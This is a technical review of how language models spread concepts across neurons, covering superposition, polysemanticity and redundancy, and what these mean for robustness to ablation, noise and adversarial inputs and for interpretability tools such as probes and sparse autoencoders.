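# Distributed Representations in Language Models: Robustness and Interpretability

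## Distributed concepts and kinds of robustness

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It turns each piece into long lists of numbers that encode facts about the text, such as whether the passage is in French, whether a name belongs to a politician, or whether a bracket is still open. Each of these concepts usually corresponds to a pattern over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. A model's internals would be easier to read if each concept had its own place, ideally a single neuron, but this seems to be rare in language models.

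Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, gave the standard definition of a distributed representation, in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each entity and each unit helps to represent many entities. A local code instead uses one unit per entity. They added that each representation is distributed within a specialised module, making it "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Connectionists of that generation also expected distributed codes to degrade gracefully, with damage slightly weakening all the representations rather than erasing one entirely.

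If distributing concepts across many neurons makes language models robust as well as hard to interpret, a more interpretable model might be more fragile. Robustness and interpretability may also have little to do with each other. Whether they are linked matters for AI safety. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a complete list of what a model represents would be a powerful tool for showing that the model will not behave in some harmful way. Such a list is easy to write only if each neuron represents one thing.

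### The parts of a model

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and carry a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. Attention heads move information between token positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately. They multiply the token's vector by a matrix, apply a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiply by a second matrix to produce the output that is added to the stream. One such function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

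*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses "neuron" to mean a single number in the output of that nonlinear function. All the numbers at one site for one token form an activation vector. A direction is an axis in the space of such vectors, and it need not line up with any neuron. The dot product of an activation vector and a direction measures how far the vector points along that direction.

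A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. When the property has a human description, "concept" will do. Researchers usually assume that each feature has a direction, so that an activation vector is a weighted sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where fᵢ is how strongly feature i is present and wᵢ is its direction. The assumption does not hold everywhere. Days of the week, for instance, can lie on a circle in a two-dimensional plane.

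There is some reason to expect features to line up with neurons inside an MLP layer, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. This reason does not apply to the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary.

### Four concepts in four neurons

Suppose a layer has four neurons and has to represent four concepts. Here are two ways to do it.

| Concept | Local code | Distributed code |
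|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0, 0, 0) | ½ (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Program code | (0, 1, 0, 0) | ½ (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Poetry | (0, 0, 1, 0) | ½ (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Law | (0, 0, 0, 1) | ½ (1, −1, −1, 1) |

In the distributed code, the first neuron has the value ½ for every concept, so its value alone doesn't distinguish French from law. But the four directions are at right angles to one another, so if the text is French and nothing else, the dot product with the French direction is 1 and the other three are 0. This code is therefore as easy to read as the local one for someone who knows the directions, though inspecting neurons one at a time reveals almost nothing. As Elhage and colleagues point out, every neuron can help represent every input even when the layer holds no more features than it has dimensions.

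### Composition and superposition

The words "local" and "distributed" have long caused trouble. Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, called them a poor taxonomy, open to misinterpretation. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, uses four codes that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe published in 1989 to split "distributed" into two ideas. Each code represents coloured shapes, four shapes in four colours, with neurons that are either on or off.

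Thorpe's local code has sixteen neurons, one for each coloured shape. It is wasteful but flexible. A later neuron can respond to black circles and white triangles, and ignore black triangles and white circles, just by adding up its inputs.

His "semi-local" code has four neurons for colour and four for shape, and a red triangle switches on one of each. Olah calls this composition, meaning that several independent features together describe the object. The drawback is that a red triangle shown with a blue square switches on the same four neurons as a red square with a blue triangle. Even so, this is about the best case for a human reader, because every neuron still has one meaning and eight meanings cover sixteen objects.

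The "highly distributed" code has only four neurons, each either on or off, which gives 2⁴ = 16 settings, one for each coloured shape. Olah describes this as maximal superposition, where superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, so that feature directions must overlap. The features here are again the sixteen coloured shapes, with no separate "red" or "square", and most of the individual colours and shapes can't be picked out by any weighted sum of the neurons.

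Thorpe's "semi-distributed" code mixes the two strategies. Neurons A and B together represent green, D and E together represent square, and each neuron also helps represent other colours or other shapes.

Olah argues, by counting states, that these codes don't fit on a single scale from local to distributed. A layer of m on/off neurons has 2ᵐ states. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ states, so n cannot exceed m. If only one item ever occurs at a time, the same layer can represent 2ᵐ items, although a later layer then needs a nonlinear step to retrieve them. Composition and superposition therefore compete for the same states. Text falls between these two cases because most features are absent from most tokens, and the states that would represent combinations that hardly ever occur can be used for other features.

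The price of superposition is interference, the false signal that active features add to the readout of another feature whose direction overlaps theirs. With directions of length 1, the dot product for feature i returns

fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

and the sum on the right is the interference. Gurnee and colleagues separate the case where just one of two overlapping features is present from the case where both are. A single nonlinear threshold copes fairly well when one is present, and much less well when both are. For two independent features that each occur once in a thousand tokens, exactly one is present about twice in a thousand tokens and both about once in a million. That is why rare features are the natural candidates for sharing. Word pairs such as "social security" and "prime factors" are an extreme case, since they can never occupy the same position.

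### Four properties that come apart

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, and a monosemantic neuron responds to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. Redundancy means storing the same information in more neurons or components than it needs, so that some can be lost. Discussions of "distributed" models often conflate polysemanticity, redundancy, superposition and the harmless case of features that are merely rotated away from the neuron axes. Very small codes are enough to distinguish these four.

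| Code | Feature directions | Polysemantic neurons | Superposition | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | (1, 0), (0, 1) | no | no | no |
| Rotated by 45° | (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) | yes | no | no |
| Copied | (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) | no | no | yes |
| Crowded | (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87) | yes | yes | no |

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the angles between feature directions, not by what neurons respond to, and uses the rotated code as an example. Both neurons in this code respond to both features, but the feature directions remain at right angles, and turning the axes back by 45° restores the aligned code without loss.

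This code is also distributed without being redundant. Deleting its second neuron leaves only 0.71 times the difference between the two features, from which neither can be recovered in general. Deleting the second neuron of the aligned code destroys one feature and leaves the other untouched. Distributing a concept therefore protects it only if the code is also redundant.

Superposition and redundancy can also occur together. For example, a network can represent five features as evenly spaced directions in a plane, and store the plane's two coordinates in neurons 1 and 2 and again in neurons 3 and 4. The four neurons then hold five overlapping features, and removing any one neuron loses no information.

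Superposition does not require a distributed representation. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a model with 100 neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The model therefore represents 200 features, each in a single neuron. It can distinguish a neuron's two meanings because information from elsewhere indicates which kind of text is being processed.

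Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition. Gurnee and colleagues note that studying a single neuron can show that it is polysemantic, but showing superposition conclusively requires identifying more features than neurons. Polysemanticity can also have other causes. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights can make features share a neuron even when neurons outnumber features. Some neurons may only look polysemantic. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) examined neurons that respond both to lenders and to riversides, and asked whether the shared word "bank" was responsible. In models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word with different meanings consistently produced more overlap than different words with the same meaning. According to Shi and colleagues,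 nobody has yet measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

### Robust to what?

Researchers test robustness to missing components by ablation. They delete a neuron, a head or a layer, or replace its output with an average or with its value on some other input, and see what the model loses. If the loss is small, the component may have had redundant copies, or it may never have done much. Later components may also have compensated for the ablated one within the same forward pass (a single run from input to output), without retraining, which is called self-repair.

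Random noise shifts many activations or weights slightly, whereas ablation removes a few entirely. Rounding a model's weights to save memory has an effect similar to noise. Inputs can also contain natural corruption, such as typing errors or, for an image model, blur. An attacker creates adversarial inputs by searching for the small change that does the most harm.

Average-case robustness is how well performance holds under random or natural disturbance. Worst-case robustness, also called adversarial robustness, is how well it holds under a disturbance chosen to do the most harm within a size limit. Interference could leave a model with high average-case robustness but low worst-case robustness. Suppose a hundred features each leak 0.05 into the readout of another feature. If the signs of the leaks are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 0.5. An attacker who can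 make all the signs agree can raise the total to 5. In the literature they surveyed, Shi and colleagues found no general result on whether superposition makes networks more robust.

Individual neurons can become easier or harder to interpret without changing a model's robustness to its inputs. Elhage and colleagues show that in a layer without a nonlinear function, one can rotate the activations, rotate the weights to match, and obtain a model that computes the same function. The rotated model gives the same answer to every input, including corrupted and adversarial ones, even if neurons that were interpretable before no longer are. Only its response to losing a single neuron is likely to differ.

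### Readable in what sense?

The least demanding kind of interpretability is detecting a concept named in advance. The standard tool is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict the concept from a model's activations. For example, a researcher collects activation vectors from French and non-French text, then fits one weight per dimension plus a constant so that the weighted sum predicts whether the text is French. A probe can detect a concept distributed across many neurons because it can put weight on all of them at once.

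A probe can succeed for a feature the network lacks, and a low probe score does not show that a feature is absent. Olah observes that a probe for "red" would succeed on Thorpe's sixteen-neuron local code, which has no red feature, by adding up the four neurons for red shapes. Shi and colleagues analyze a case where two independent on/off features share one dimension, so that h = f₁ − f₂. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A ReLU readout is wrong only when both features are on, and for features present 1% of the time it explains about 99% of the variance.

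To explain a computation causally, a researcher has to identify which internal features produce the output and through which steps, which requires intervening on the model and observing how its behaviour changes. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that detect French text, and then ablated them. Removing one such neuron raised the loss (the model's prediction error) by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. In the larger model, the neuron detected French well but had little causal importance. Redundancy, self-repair or a small role from the start could each explain the gap, and the ablation alone is not enough to tell which does. Interventions can also mislead. *Perturbation* (2026) cites evidence that distributed alignment search, a method that trains directly for a causal effect on the output, finds spurious structure even in untrained models.

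The most demanding kind is listing all the concepts a model represents, which Elhage and colleagues want for safety claims. Probes cannot do this, because someone must first think of each concept to probe for. Researchers usually try a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a wide auxiliary network trained to rebuild activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called latents. It computes a long list of latent values from the activation vector, nearly all of them zero, then multiplies each value by its direction and adds the results to get an approximate copy. Training rewards an accurate copy and few active latents, and uses no labels. The researcher chooses the number of latents beforehand, so that number is not a count of the model's features. Gemma Scope, which presents a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, warns that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

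## Mathematical arguments: when spreading a concept protects it

Connectionists used small simulations to support the claim that distributed codes degrade gracefully. In their 1986 chapter, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart describe a network that learned to map 20 three-letter strings to 20 meanings. It had 30 input units for letters, a middle layer of 20 units that used a distributed code for the words, and 30 output units for elements of meaning. The meanings were random, so the spelling of one word gave no clue to the meaning of another.

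The trained network gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle unit typically made several words slightly less reliable instead of making one word fail completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times (1.4%). A local code with one middle unit per word would lose one of the 20 words, and so fail 5% of the tests if they covered the words evenly.

This result depended on spare capacity. The middle layer had 20 units, although five on/off units are enough to tell 20 words apart (2⁵ = 32). Connections among the output units also pulled a nearly correct pattern towards the closest meaning the network had learned. This clean-up also shaped the errors. The error rate rose gently, but in 83 of the 140 errors the output was exactly the meaning of another word. Hinton and colleagues compare these errors to those of patients with brain damage who read PEACH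 aloud as "apricot".

The chapter also contains a calculation from which one can work out what this protection costs. In a simplified network, each word switches on u middle units, and each middle unit responds to w different words. An active middle unit supports every element of meaning that occurs in any of its words, and an element switches on only if all u active units support it. The right elements always pass this test. A wrong one passes by chance with probability

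f = [1 − (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹]ᵘ

where p is the fraction of words that contain the element. With p = 0.01, w = 20 and u = 10, this is about 2.5 in 100 million. But the design has no tolerance for damage, because one missing connection switches off a correct element. Hinton and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold and adding middle units to make up for the extra false positives. If nine supporters out of ten are enough, the false-positive rate rises about fiftyfold. Using 13 active units per word with a threshold of 12 brings it below its original value, and requires 30% more middle units.

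When Hinton and colleagues added noise to all the connections of the middle layer, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 64.3%, a larger drop than the loss of one unit caused. The network then relearned much faster than it had learned at first, and even words left out of the retraining recovered, because all the words share the same weights. A network with a separate unit for each word would not recover in this way. A damaged model gets this benefit only if someone retrains it.

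Much of the chapter's case for distributed codes concerned their efficiency rather than their resistance to damage. If n units respond to wide, overlapping zones of a k-dimensional space, the accuracy with which they locate a point is proportional to n·rᵏ⁻¹, where r is the radius of the zones. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate, as long as few points are present at once. Such a code is efficient because it uses nearly all its activity patterns, but protection against damage requires leaving some unused, so the two advantages that connectionists claimed for distributed codes conflict.

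### One neuron or a hundred

To isolate the effect of spreading, suppose there is a single concept with strength 1. In the local code, one neuron has the value 1, and the next layer multiplies it by a weight of 1. In the spread code, 100 neurons have the value 0.1 each, and the next layer multiplies each by a weight of 0.1 and adds the results, which also gives 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

If each neuron is deleted with probability 0.1, the local code has a 10% chance of losing the concept entirely. The spread code loses about ten of its 100 neurons, which lowers its reading to about 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The average reading is 0.9 for both codes, so spreading the concept reduces the variance but not the average loss.

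Whether lower variance helps depends on how high a reading the next layer requires. If it requires a reading above 0.5, the spread code practically never fails, because at least half the neurons would have to be lost. If it requires at least 0.95, the spread code fails about 94% of the time and the local code only 10%. Spreading replaces a rare total loss with a small loss that nearly always happens, which is useful if later layers can work despite the small loss or rescale to correct it.

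A hundred neurons can hold a hundred concepts in either code, because the spread code can use 100 patterns of +0.1 and −0.1 at right angles to one another. When one concept is active, random deletion causes an average total squared error of 0.1 across the 100 readings in both codes. In the local code, all of this error falls on the active concept's reading, whereas in the spread code that reading accounts for only about 0.011 and the rest appears as false signals of around 0.03 in each of the other 99 readings.

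A threshold easily removes these false signals when few concepts are active. But if all 100 are active with random signs, the false signals in each reading add up to about 0.3, and a threshold at half strength fails about 9% of the time, which is hardly better than the local code. For the same reason, the rotated two-neuron code in the previous section gained nothing from being distributed. Its two features could take any values at once, so it had no unused patterns. A layer in which most concepts are usually absent has many unused patterns, even if it holds as many concepts as neurons.

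Noise that shifts every neuron behaves differently from deletion. Suppose each neuron receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The noise in the local reading then has standard deviation σ. The spread reading adds up 100 noise terms with weights of 0.1, so its noise has standard deviation 0.1 × √100 × σ = σ. Rotating a code cannot reduce this noise, because it has the same standard deviation in every direction.

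Repeating a concept at full strength across many neurons can protect it from noise. If all 100 neurons have the value 1 and each is read with a weight of 0.01, the reading is still 1, but its noise falls from σ to σ/10. However, the 100 neurons now carry one concept instead of 100.

| Code | Values and weights | Reading after deleting 10% at random | Noise in the reading | Concepts in 100 neurons |
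|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 neuron at 1, weight 1 | 0.9 ± 0.3 | σ | 100 |
| Spread | 100 neurons at 0.1, weights 0.1 | 0.9 ± 0.03 | σ | 100 |
| Repeated | 100 neurons at 1, weights 0.01 | 0.9 ± 0.03 | σ/10 | 1 |

The repeated code resists noise because its total signal is stronger. A single neuron with the value 10 and a weight of 0.1 would resist this noise equally well, if neurons can reach such values, but deleting that neuron would still destroy the concept.

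Spreading a concept without repeating it can make it more vulnerable to an attacker. If the attacker can shift every neuron by up to ε, the local reading moves by at most ε. The spread reading can move by as much as 100 × 0.1 × ε = 10ε, because the attacker can push each neuron in the harmful direction. The repeated reading moves by at most ε. If the limit applies instead to the total length of the disturbance, the attacker can move the local and spread readings equally far, and the repeated reading only a tenth as far.

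### Why robustness needs redundancy

These examples suggest that protection always comes from patterns the code does not use. *CodNN* (Raviv, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for a simple type of neuron. Each input is +1 or −1, and the neuron outputs +1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and −1 otherwise. Damage can erase an input, which sets it to 0, or flip its sign.

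Without redundancy, such a neuron cannot tolerate one erasure unless its output is always the same. If the output varies, some two input patterns differ in just one position and produce different outputs. Erasing that position makes the two patterns identical, so the neuron gives the wrong output for one of them. The proof assumes that every combination of inputs can occur, and it holds whether the inputs represent concepts individually or in combination.

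Redundancy can take more than one form, and some forms are much cheaper than others. Raviv and colleagues use the example of a neuron that outputs the sign of x₁ + x₂ − x₃. The sum can be as close to zero as 1 or −1, so an erasure can bring it to zero and change the output. Supplying each input twice doubles the sum, which is enough to survive any single erasure, but it takes three extra inputs. The alternative is to add one extra input, the product x₁x₂x₃. The sum

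x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + x₁x₂x₃

is always 2 or −2, so losing any one of its four terms leaves the sign intact.

Raviv and colleagues compare codes by dividing the margin, which is the total change in the inputs needed to reach the threshold, by the number of inputs. In this example the original neuron scores 1/3. Duplicating the inputs gives 2/6, and they prove that copying never improves this ratio. Adding the product gives 2/4. For n inputs with weights of +1 or −1, the product code scores 2/(n + 1).

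Mixtures need fewer neurons than copies, but they are also harder to interpret. A copy of an input has the same meaning as the original, so a network that used only copies could be robust and have one concept per neuron. The product of the three inputs is +1 whenever an even number of them are −1, which is unlikely to match anything a person would name. Robustness therefore doesn't require polysemantic neurons, but mixtures have an advantage over copies when the number of neurons is limited.

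### Capacity over many layers

Damage can build up as information passes through a deep network. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) treats each layer as a noisy communication channel whose capacity C is the most information it can pass on reliably.

They begin with the case without noise. Suppose each feature is absent with probability S and carries H bits of information when present. An ideal code then needs R neurons per feature, where

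R = 1 − S + (1/H)[−S log S − (1 − S) log(1 − S)]

For features present 1% of the time, with H = 32 bits, R is about 0.0125, or 80 features per neuron. Marshall and Kirchner compared the formula with the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues and found a good fit, except in stretches where the networks had learned a more robust code that used more neurons than necessary. The formula is a limit on what any code could do, though. It assumes each neuron can also carry H bits, and it allows any decoder, however complicated.

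The noise they study is dropout, a training method that sets a random fraction D of a layer's neurons to zero at each step. If the code has no redundancy, each layer loses a fraction D of whatever information reached it. After N layers, the remaining capacity is

C(1 − D)ᴺ

With error correction it can stay at

C(1 − D)

however many layers there are. For D = 0.1 and N = 10, that is about 35% of the original capacity against 90%. For N = 50 it is 0.5% against 90%.

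The difference comes from repair between layers. With a redundant code, each layer can reconstruct the information from the missing neurons and encode the full message again before the next round of dropout. Without redundancy, information lost in layer 3 cannot be recovered later. Error correction requires every layer to reserve a fraction D of its capacity from the start, which leaves less room for features. Dropout does reduce the number of features that small networks represent effectively.

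The formal proof covers a single dropout layer. Its upper bound comes from a standard result about channels that erase symbols. For the lower bound, Marshall and Kirchner construct a code that never uses the value zero, so every zero the next layer receives marks a neuron that dropout has removed. In real networks with ReLU neurons, a zero is ambiguous because these neurons often output zero in normal operation. Keeping C(1 − D) over many layers also requires each layer to recover the missing values, and the proof does not show that an ordinary layer can.

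Marshall and Kirchner tested whether training can find such a code. They trained a very deep network with dropout to reproduce its input, and estimated how much information about the input each layer kept. The information shrank exponentially with depth in a comparison network without this training, but not in the trained network. This shows that a network can learn some form of error correction when its only task is to preserve information and damage occurs throughout training. A language model has a different task, and may have been trained without dropout.

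### Signs of redundancy in activations

To measure redundancy without knowing the code, Marshall and Kirchner collect a layer's activations on many inputs and compute their covariance matrix, which records how the neurons vary together. Its eigenvalues, ordered from largest to smallest, give the variance along each of the layer's main directions of variation. In a redundant code, a few directions should carry most of the variance, so the eigenvalues fall off steeply. They fall off slowly in a code with no redundancy, which uses all its directions.

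The four small codes from the previous section illustrate this. If the features vary independently with variance 1, the aligned code has eigenvalues 1 and 1. The copied code, which stores two features in four neurons, has eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the zeros indicate redundancy. The rotated code has the same eigenvalues as the aligned code, although both its neurons are polysemantic. The eigenvalues therefore measure redundancy, at least of a linear kind, but do not measure whether individual neurons are readable.

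In trained networks the eigenvalues roughly follow a power law, with the k-th one proportional to kᵅ. The exponent α is negative, and a more negative value means a steeper fall. Marshall and Kirchner estimate the resulting capacity for a layer of m neurons as

C − |α| m log(m/e)

where e is about 2.718. Their derivation seems to use the variance where the standard deviation belongs, which would make the true loss about half as large, but a steeper fall still means less capacity.

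Their main test was an image autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and then rebuilds them. Its exponent was slightly below −1 in the early layers, above −1 in the middle and below −1 again at the end, which suggests more redundancy at both ends than in the middle. Training with more dropout generally gave steeper spectra. In the later layers it also produced a step, with some large eigenvalues followed by a sharp drop, as expected from an error-correcting code. The step was less sharp than a purely linear code would produce.

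A steep spectrum has other possible causes. Natural images themselves have an exponent of about −1, so an early layer can inherit its slope from the data. Features that differ in frequency or strength would also produce unequal eigenvalues, even without redundancy. The comparison between dropout rates is stronger evidence than the slope of any one network, because the data stayed the same. The paper also describes the experiment inconsistently. The main text describes a network trained on ImageNet without dropout, while the methods section describes one trained on the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset with a dropout rate of 0.2.

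Marshall and Kirchner examined one language model, OpenAI's GPT-2 XL (2019). Its exponent stayed above −1 at every depth, so by their measure its code is less redundant than the code in the image network's first and last layers. They did not train language models with different amounts of dropout, delete neurons from GPT-2 XL, or add noise to it, so they did not test whether its exponent predicts how robust it is.

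### Whether redundant codes are easier to read

If dense codes are fragile and hard to read, and redundancy makes them more robust, then redundancy might also make them easier to read. Marshall and Kirchner conjecture that dense codes become less interpretable as they approach the limit of efficiency, and they construct a task where they can prove this under a common assumption in cryptography.

The network receives a prime number p, a number g and an exponent x, and must output gˣ modulo p, the remainder when gˣ is divided by p, which is easy to compute. An optimal code in the last layer keeps only what the output requires, so it holds gˣ modulo p and no other information about x. Anyone who could recover x from that layer in a reasonable time could solve the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible for well-chosen primes.

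The argument shows that no general method can recover everything about the input from an efficient code, but it doesn't show that typical concepts in a language model are hard to find. "Decoding" here means recovering the input x from the last layer, whereas a researcher usually wants to know what the layer represents, which in this case is simply gˣ modulo p. Recovering x is hard because of the function the network computes, and x would be just as hard to recover from a layer that held the same number in a plain local code.

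Marshall and Kirchner expect noise to discourage codes with one concept per neuron, but call it "unclear" whether the resulting redundant code makes a whole layer easier to interpret. They tested a related hypothesis, that linear readouts work better on redundant codes. They showed the image network a moving dot and took random projections of each layer, which are randomly weighted sums of its neurons' activations. In networks trained with more dropout, these sums changed more smoothly as the dot moved and explained more of the variance in the input.

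The smoothness has a mathematical explanation. The average movement in a random projection is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues, which stays finite however wide the layer is if α is below −1 and grows without limit if α is above −1. But a random projection that tracks a dot moving around a picture has recovered a coarse property of the input. Such properties can be easy to read from a code even when its individual concepts are thoroughly mixed.

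The results on GPT-2 XL are harder to interpret. Marshall and Kirchner had GPT-4 write explanations of single neurons and of random projections. Another model used each explanation to predict activations on new text, and they scored the explanation by how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. Scores for single neurons were relatively high in the first layers, fell until about two-thirds of the way through the model, and rose again towards the end. Random projections showed the opposite pattern. Combinations of neurons may therefore be easier to explain in the layers where single neurons are hard to explain. But the results come from only one model, and they don't show that more redundancy would have raised either set of scores.

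### Interference and noise share one margin

Apart from the ideal code in the capacity formula, the codes so far had at least as many neurons as concepts. In superposition there are more concepts than neurons, so concepts interfere with each other even before any damage. The clearest results on how this interference combines with damage come from hyperdimensional computing, which represents data with very long, usually random, vectors. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020) derived bounds that apply to any code that adds overlapping directions.

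Each item gets a codeword of length L, for example a list of d random entries that are all +1 or −1, in which case L = √d. The code for a set of items is the sum of their codewords. To test whether an item is in the set, one takes the dot product of its codeword with the sum and checks whether it exceeds L²/2. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two codewords as a fraction of L², let s be the number of items in the set, and let ρ be the most that noise can change any of the dot products. Thomas and colleagues prove that the test always gives the right answer if

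ρ/L² + sμ < ½

The first term is noise and the second is interference, and together they must fit within a margin of one half. Adding codewords raises μ and activating more items raises s, and either change leaves less room for noise. Superposition therefore reduces robustness unless the vectors also get longer.

Suppose a code represents 100,000 items in 10,000 dimensions. Under Thomas and colleagues' bound, random codewords have a μ of at most about 0.074 with 99% probability. Three active items then reduce the margin by 0.22, and six reduce it by 0.45. With three, the code tolerates Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 4.8 on every entry, even though each codeword's entries are only +1 or −1. With six, the limit falls to 0.9.

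With three items active, the guarantee covers any disturbance shorter than 28% of a codeword's length, even one chosen by an attacker. With six active, it covers only disturbances shorter than 5%. In this example, random noise can be about 17 times as long as an adversarial disturbance before the guarantee fails. The gap grows roughly with the square root of the dimension, because random noise spreads over all directions while an attacker can aim at one. A long distributed code can therefore be very robust on average without having comparable protection in the worst case.

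These limits are pessimistic because they hold for every possible set of items at once. Thomas and colleagues also give a weaker guarantee for one set chosen in advance. Without noise, it allows around 74 active items in this example, while the strict version allows six.

As in the hundred-neuron example, codewords can tolerate noise several times the size of an entry because each entry has full strength, so codewords with more entries carry a stronger total signal. If every codeword were scaled down to norm 1, adding dimensions would still reduce interference but would no longer average out noise on each neuron. Sparse codewords, in which only a fraction p of the entries are nonzero, are less robust because their total signal is weaker. Thomas and colleagues show that an adversary can corrupt them with a total change proportional to p, so a codeword with 1% of its entries active has a hundredth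 of the protection of a dense one with the same overlap.

### Damage covered and assumptions about training

The argument for spreading a concept is strongest when single neurons are deleted at random. It does not extend to equal noise on every neuron or to deliberately chosen disturbances. Most of the calculations also assume that failures are independent, but deleting an attention head or a layer removes many neurons together, along with any spare copies of the concept in the same component. The theory fits typing errors and other natural corruption of the input less well, because they change which features are active and don't just disturb a fixed code.

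The arguments also differ widely in how they assume a network acquires its code. Raviv and colleagues design the redundancy by hand and leave training unchanged. Thomas and colleagues draw codewords at random and assume the reader has a list of them. Marshall and Kirchner rely on training with dropout, which penalises any code that fails when neurons are missing.

Training without such damage does not directly encourage redundancy, and it discourages redundancy when neurons are scarce, because spare capacity could hold useful features. Networks often tolerate some faults anyway. Raviv and colleagues mention a conjecture that this is because networks usually have more neurons than they need, but they note that rigorous guarantees are lacking. They also note that computing the margin of even a single neuron is NP-complete in general, so no efficient method is known. In practice, researchers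 therefore have to damage a language model and measure what it loses to find out how much redundancy it has.

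## Experiments on shared directions and adversarial inputs

The bound of Thomas and colleagues applies to random codewords, but a trained network learns its own directions. To test whether those directions make the network vulnerable, researchers need a network whose features they know in advance. Elhage and colleagues built one in 2022, and several later experiments on superposition and adversarial inputs use it or a similar one.

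### How sparsity brings on superposition

In this toy model, the input x is a list of n made-up feature values. Each value is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, by computing

h = Wx

where column i of the matrix W is the direction wᵢ of feature i. It then tries to rebuild the list by reading along the same directions:

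x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Entry i of Wᵀh is the dot product of wᵢ and h, and b adds a learned constant, the bias, to each entry. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

Elhage and colleagues trained such networks to represent 20 features of decreasing importance in five dimensions. A version without the ReLU always represented the five most important features along perpendicular directions and ignored the others. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always present. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them along overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones.

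A network with two equally important features and one dimension shows why. Let p = 1 − S be the chance that each feature is present. The network can drop one feature and always output its average value, which gives an average squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can give the two features opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. As in the on/off version described earlier, the ReLU readout is then wrong only when both features are present, so the average squared error is p²/3.

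| Chance that a feature is present | Error if the network drops one | Error if the two share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing produces less error than dropping a feature when each feature is present less than about 57% of the time. Without the ReLU, a feature on its own would also make the other's readout negative, so sharing in this way would produce at least twice as much error as dropping a feature, however rare the features were. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks also switch abruptly between these strategies, which they compare to a phase change in physics.

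With more features and dimensions, pairs of opposite directions remained common, but directions also formed triangles, pentagons and other regular figures. Features that tended to occur together had directions at right angles when there were enough dimensions, while features that rarely did were more likely to share a dimension. The vector for a learned feature has a length of about 1 and that for an ignored feature about 0, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of features the network represents. Dividing this sum by m, the number of dimensions, gives the number of features per dimension, and a value above 1 indicates superposition.

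### What overlap gives an attacker

Suppose 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and an attacker can change the input by a total length of at most 0.1. Raising each of the 100 features by 0.01 reaches this limit, because 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the target's readout, so together they shift it by 0.1, although the target feature has not changed. If the same changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the shift is typically about 0.01. A bias of −0.05 would remove the random shift entirely but only halve the attacker's shift.

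In a network without overlap, the attacker could still move the readout by 0.1, but only by changing the target feature, which is a real change in the input. With overlap, the attacker can combine both routes. For directions of length 1, and ignoring the bias and the ReLU, the largest possible shift from a perturbation of length ε is

ε √(1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²)

which is 0.14 in this example. The quantity under the root is 2 here. It is also how Elhage and colleagues count the features that share feature i's dimension, so the squared error that an attacker can cause should grow in proportion to the number of features per dimension.

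Their experiment fits this prediction. They limited the attack to 10% of the average length of an input vector and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. The usual way to find attacks, following the gradient of the loss, worked poorly on very sparse inputs because the ReLU outputs were zero 99% of the time, so there was often no gradient to follow. Elhage and colleagues therefore calculated the best attack on each feature directly from W and used the most harmful one.

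"Toy Models of Superposition" also reports experiments with adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked inputs. This reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks as large as 80% of the input vector's length. The researchers were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since there are good explanations that do not involve it.

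### Changing superposition, then changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025) made a much stronger claim in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, arguing that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions, with features present between 10% and 100% of the time. To attack each network, they added a little noise to the input to avoid missing gradients, then took a single gradient step.

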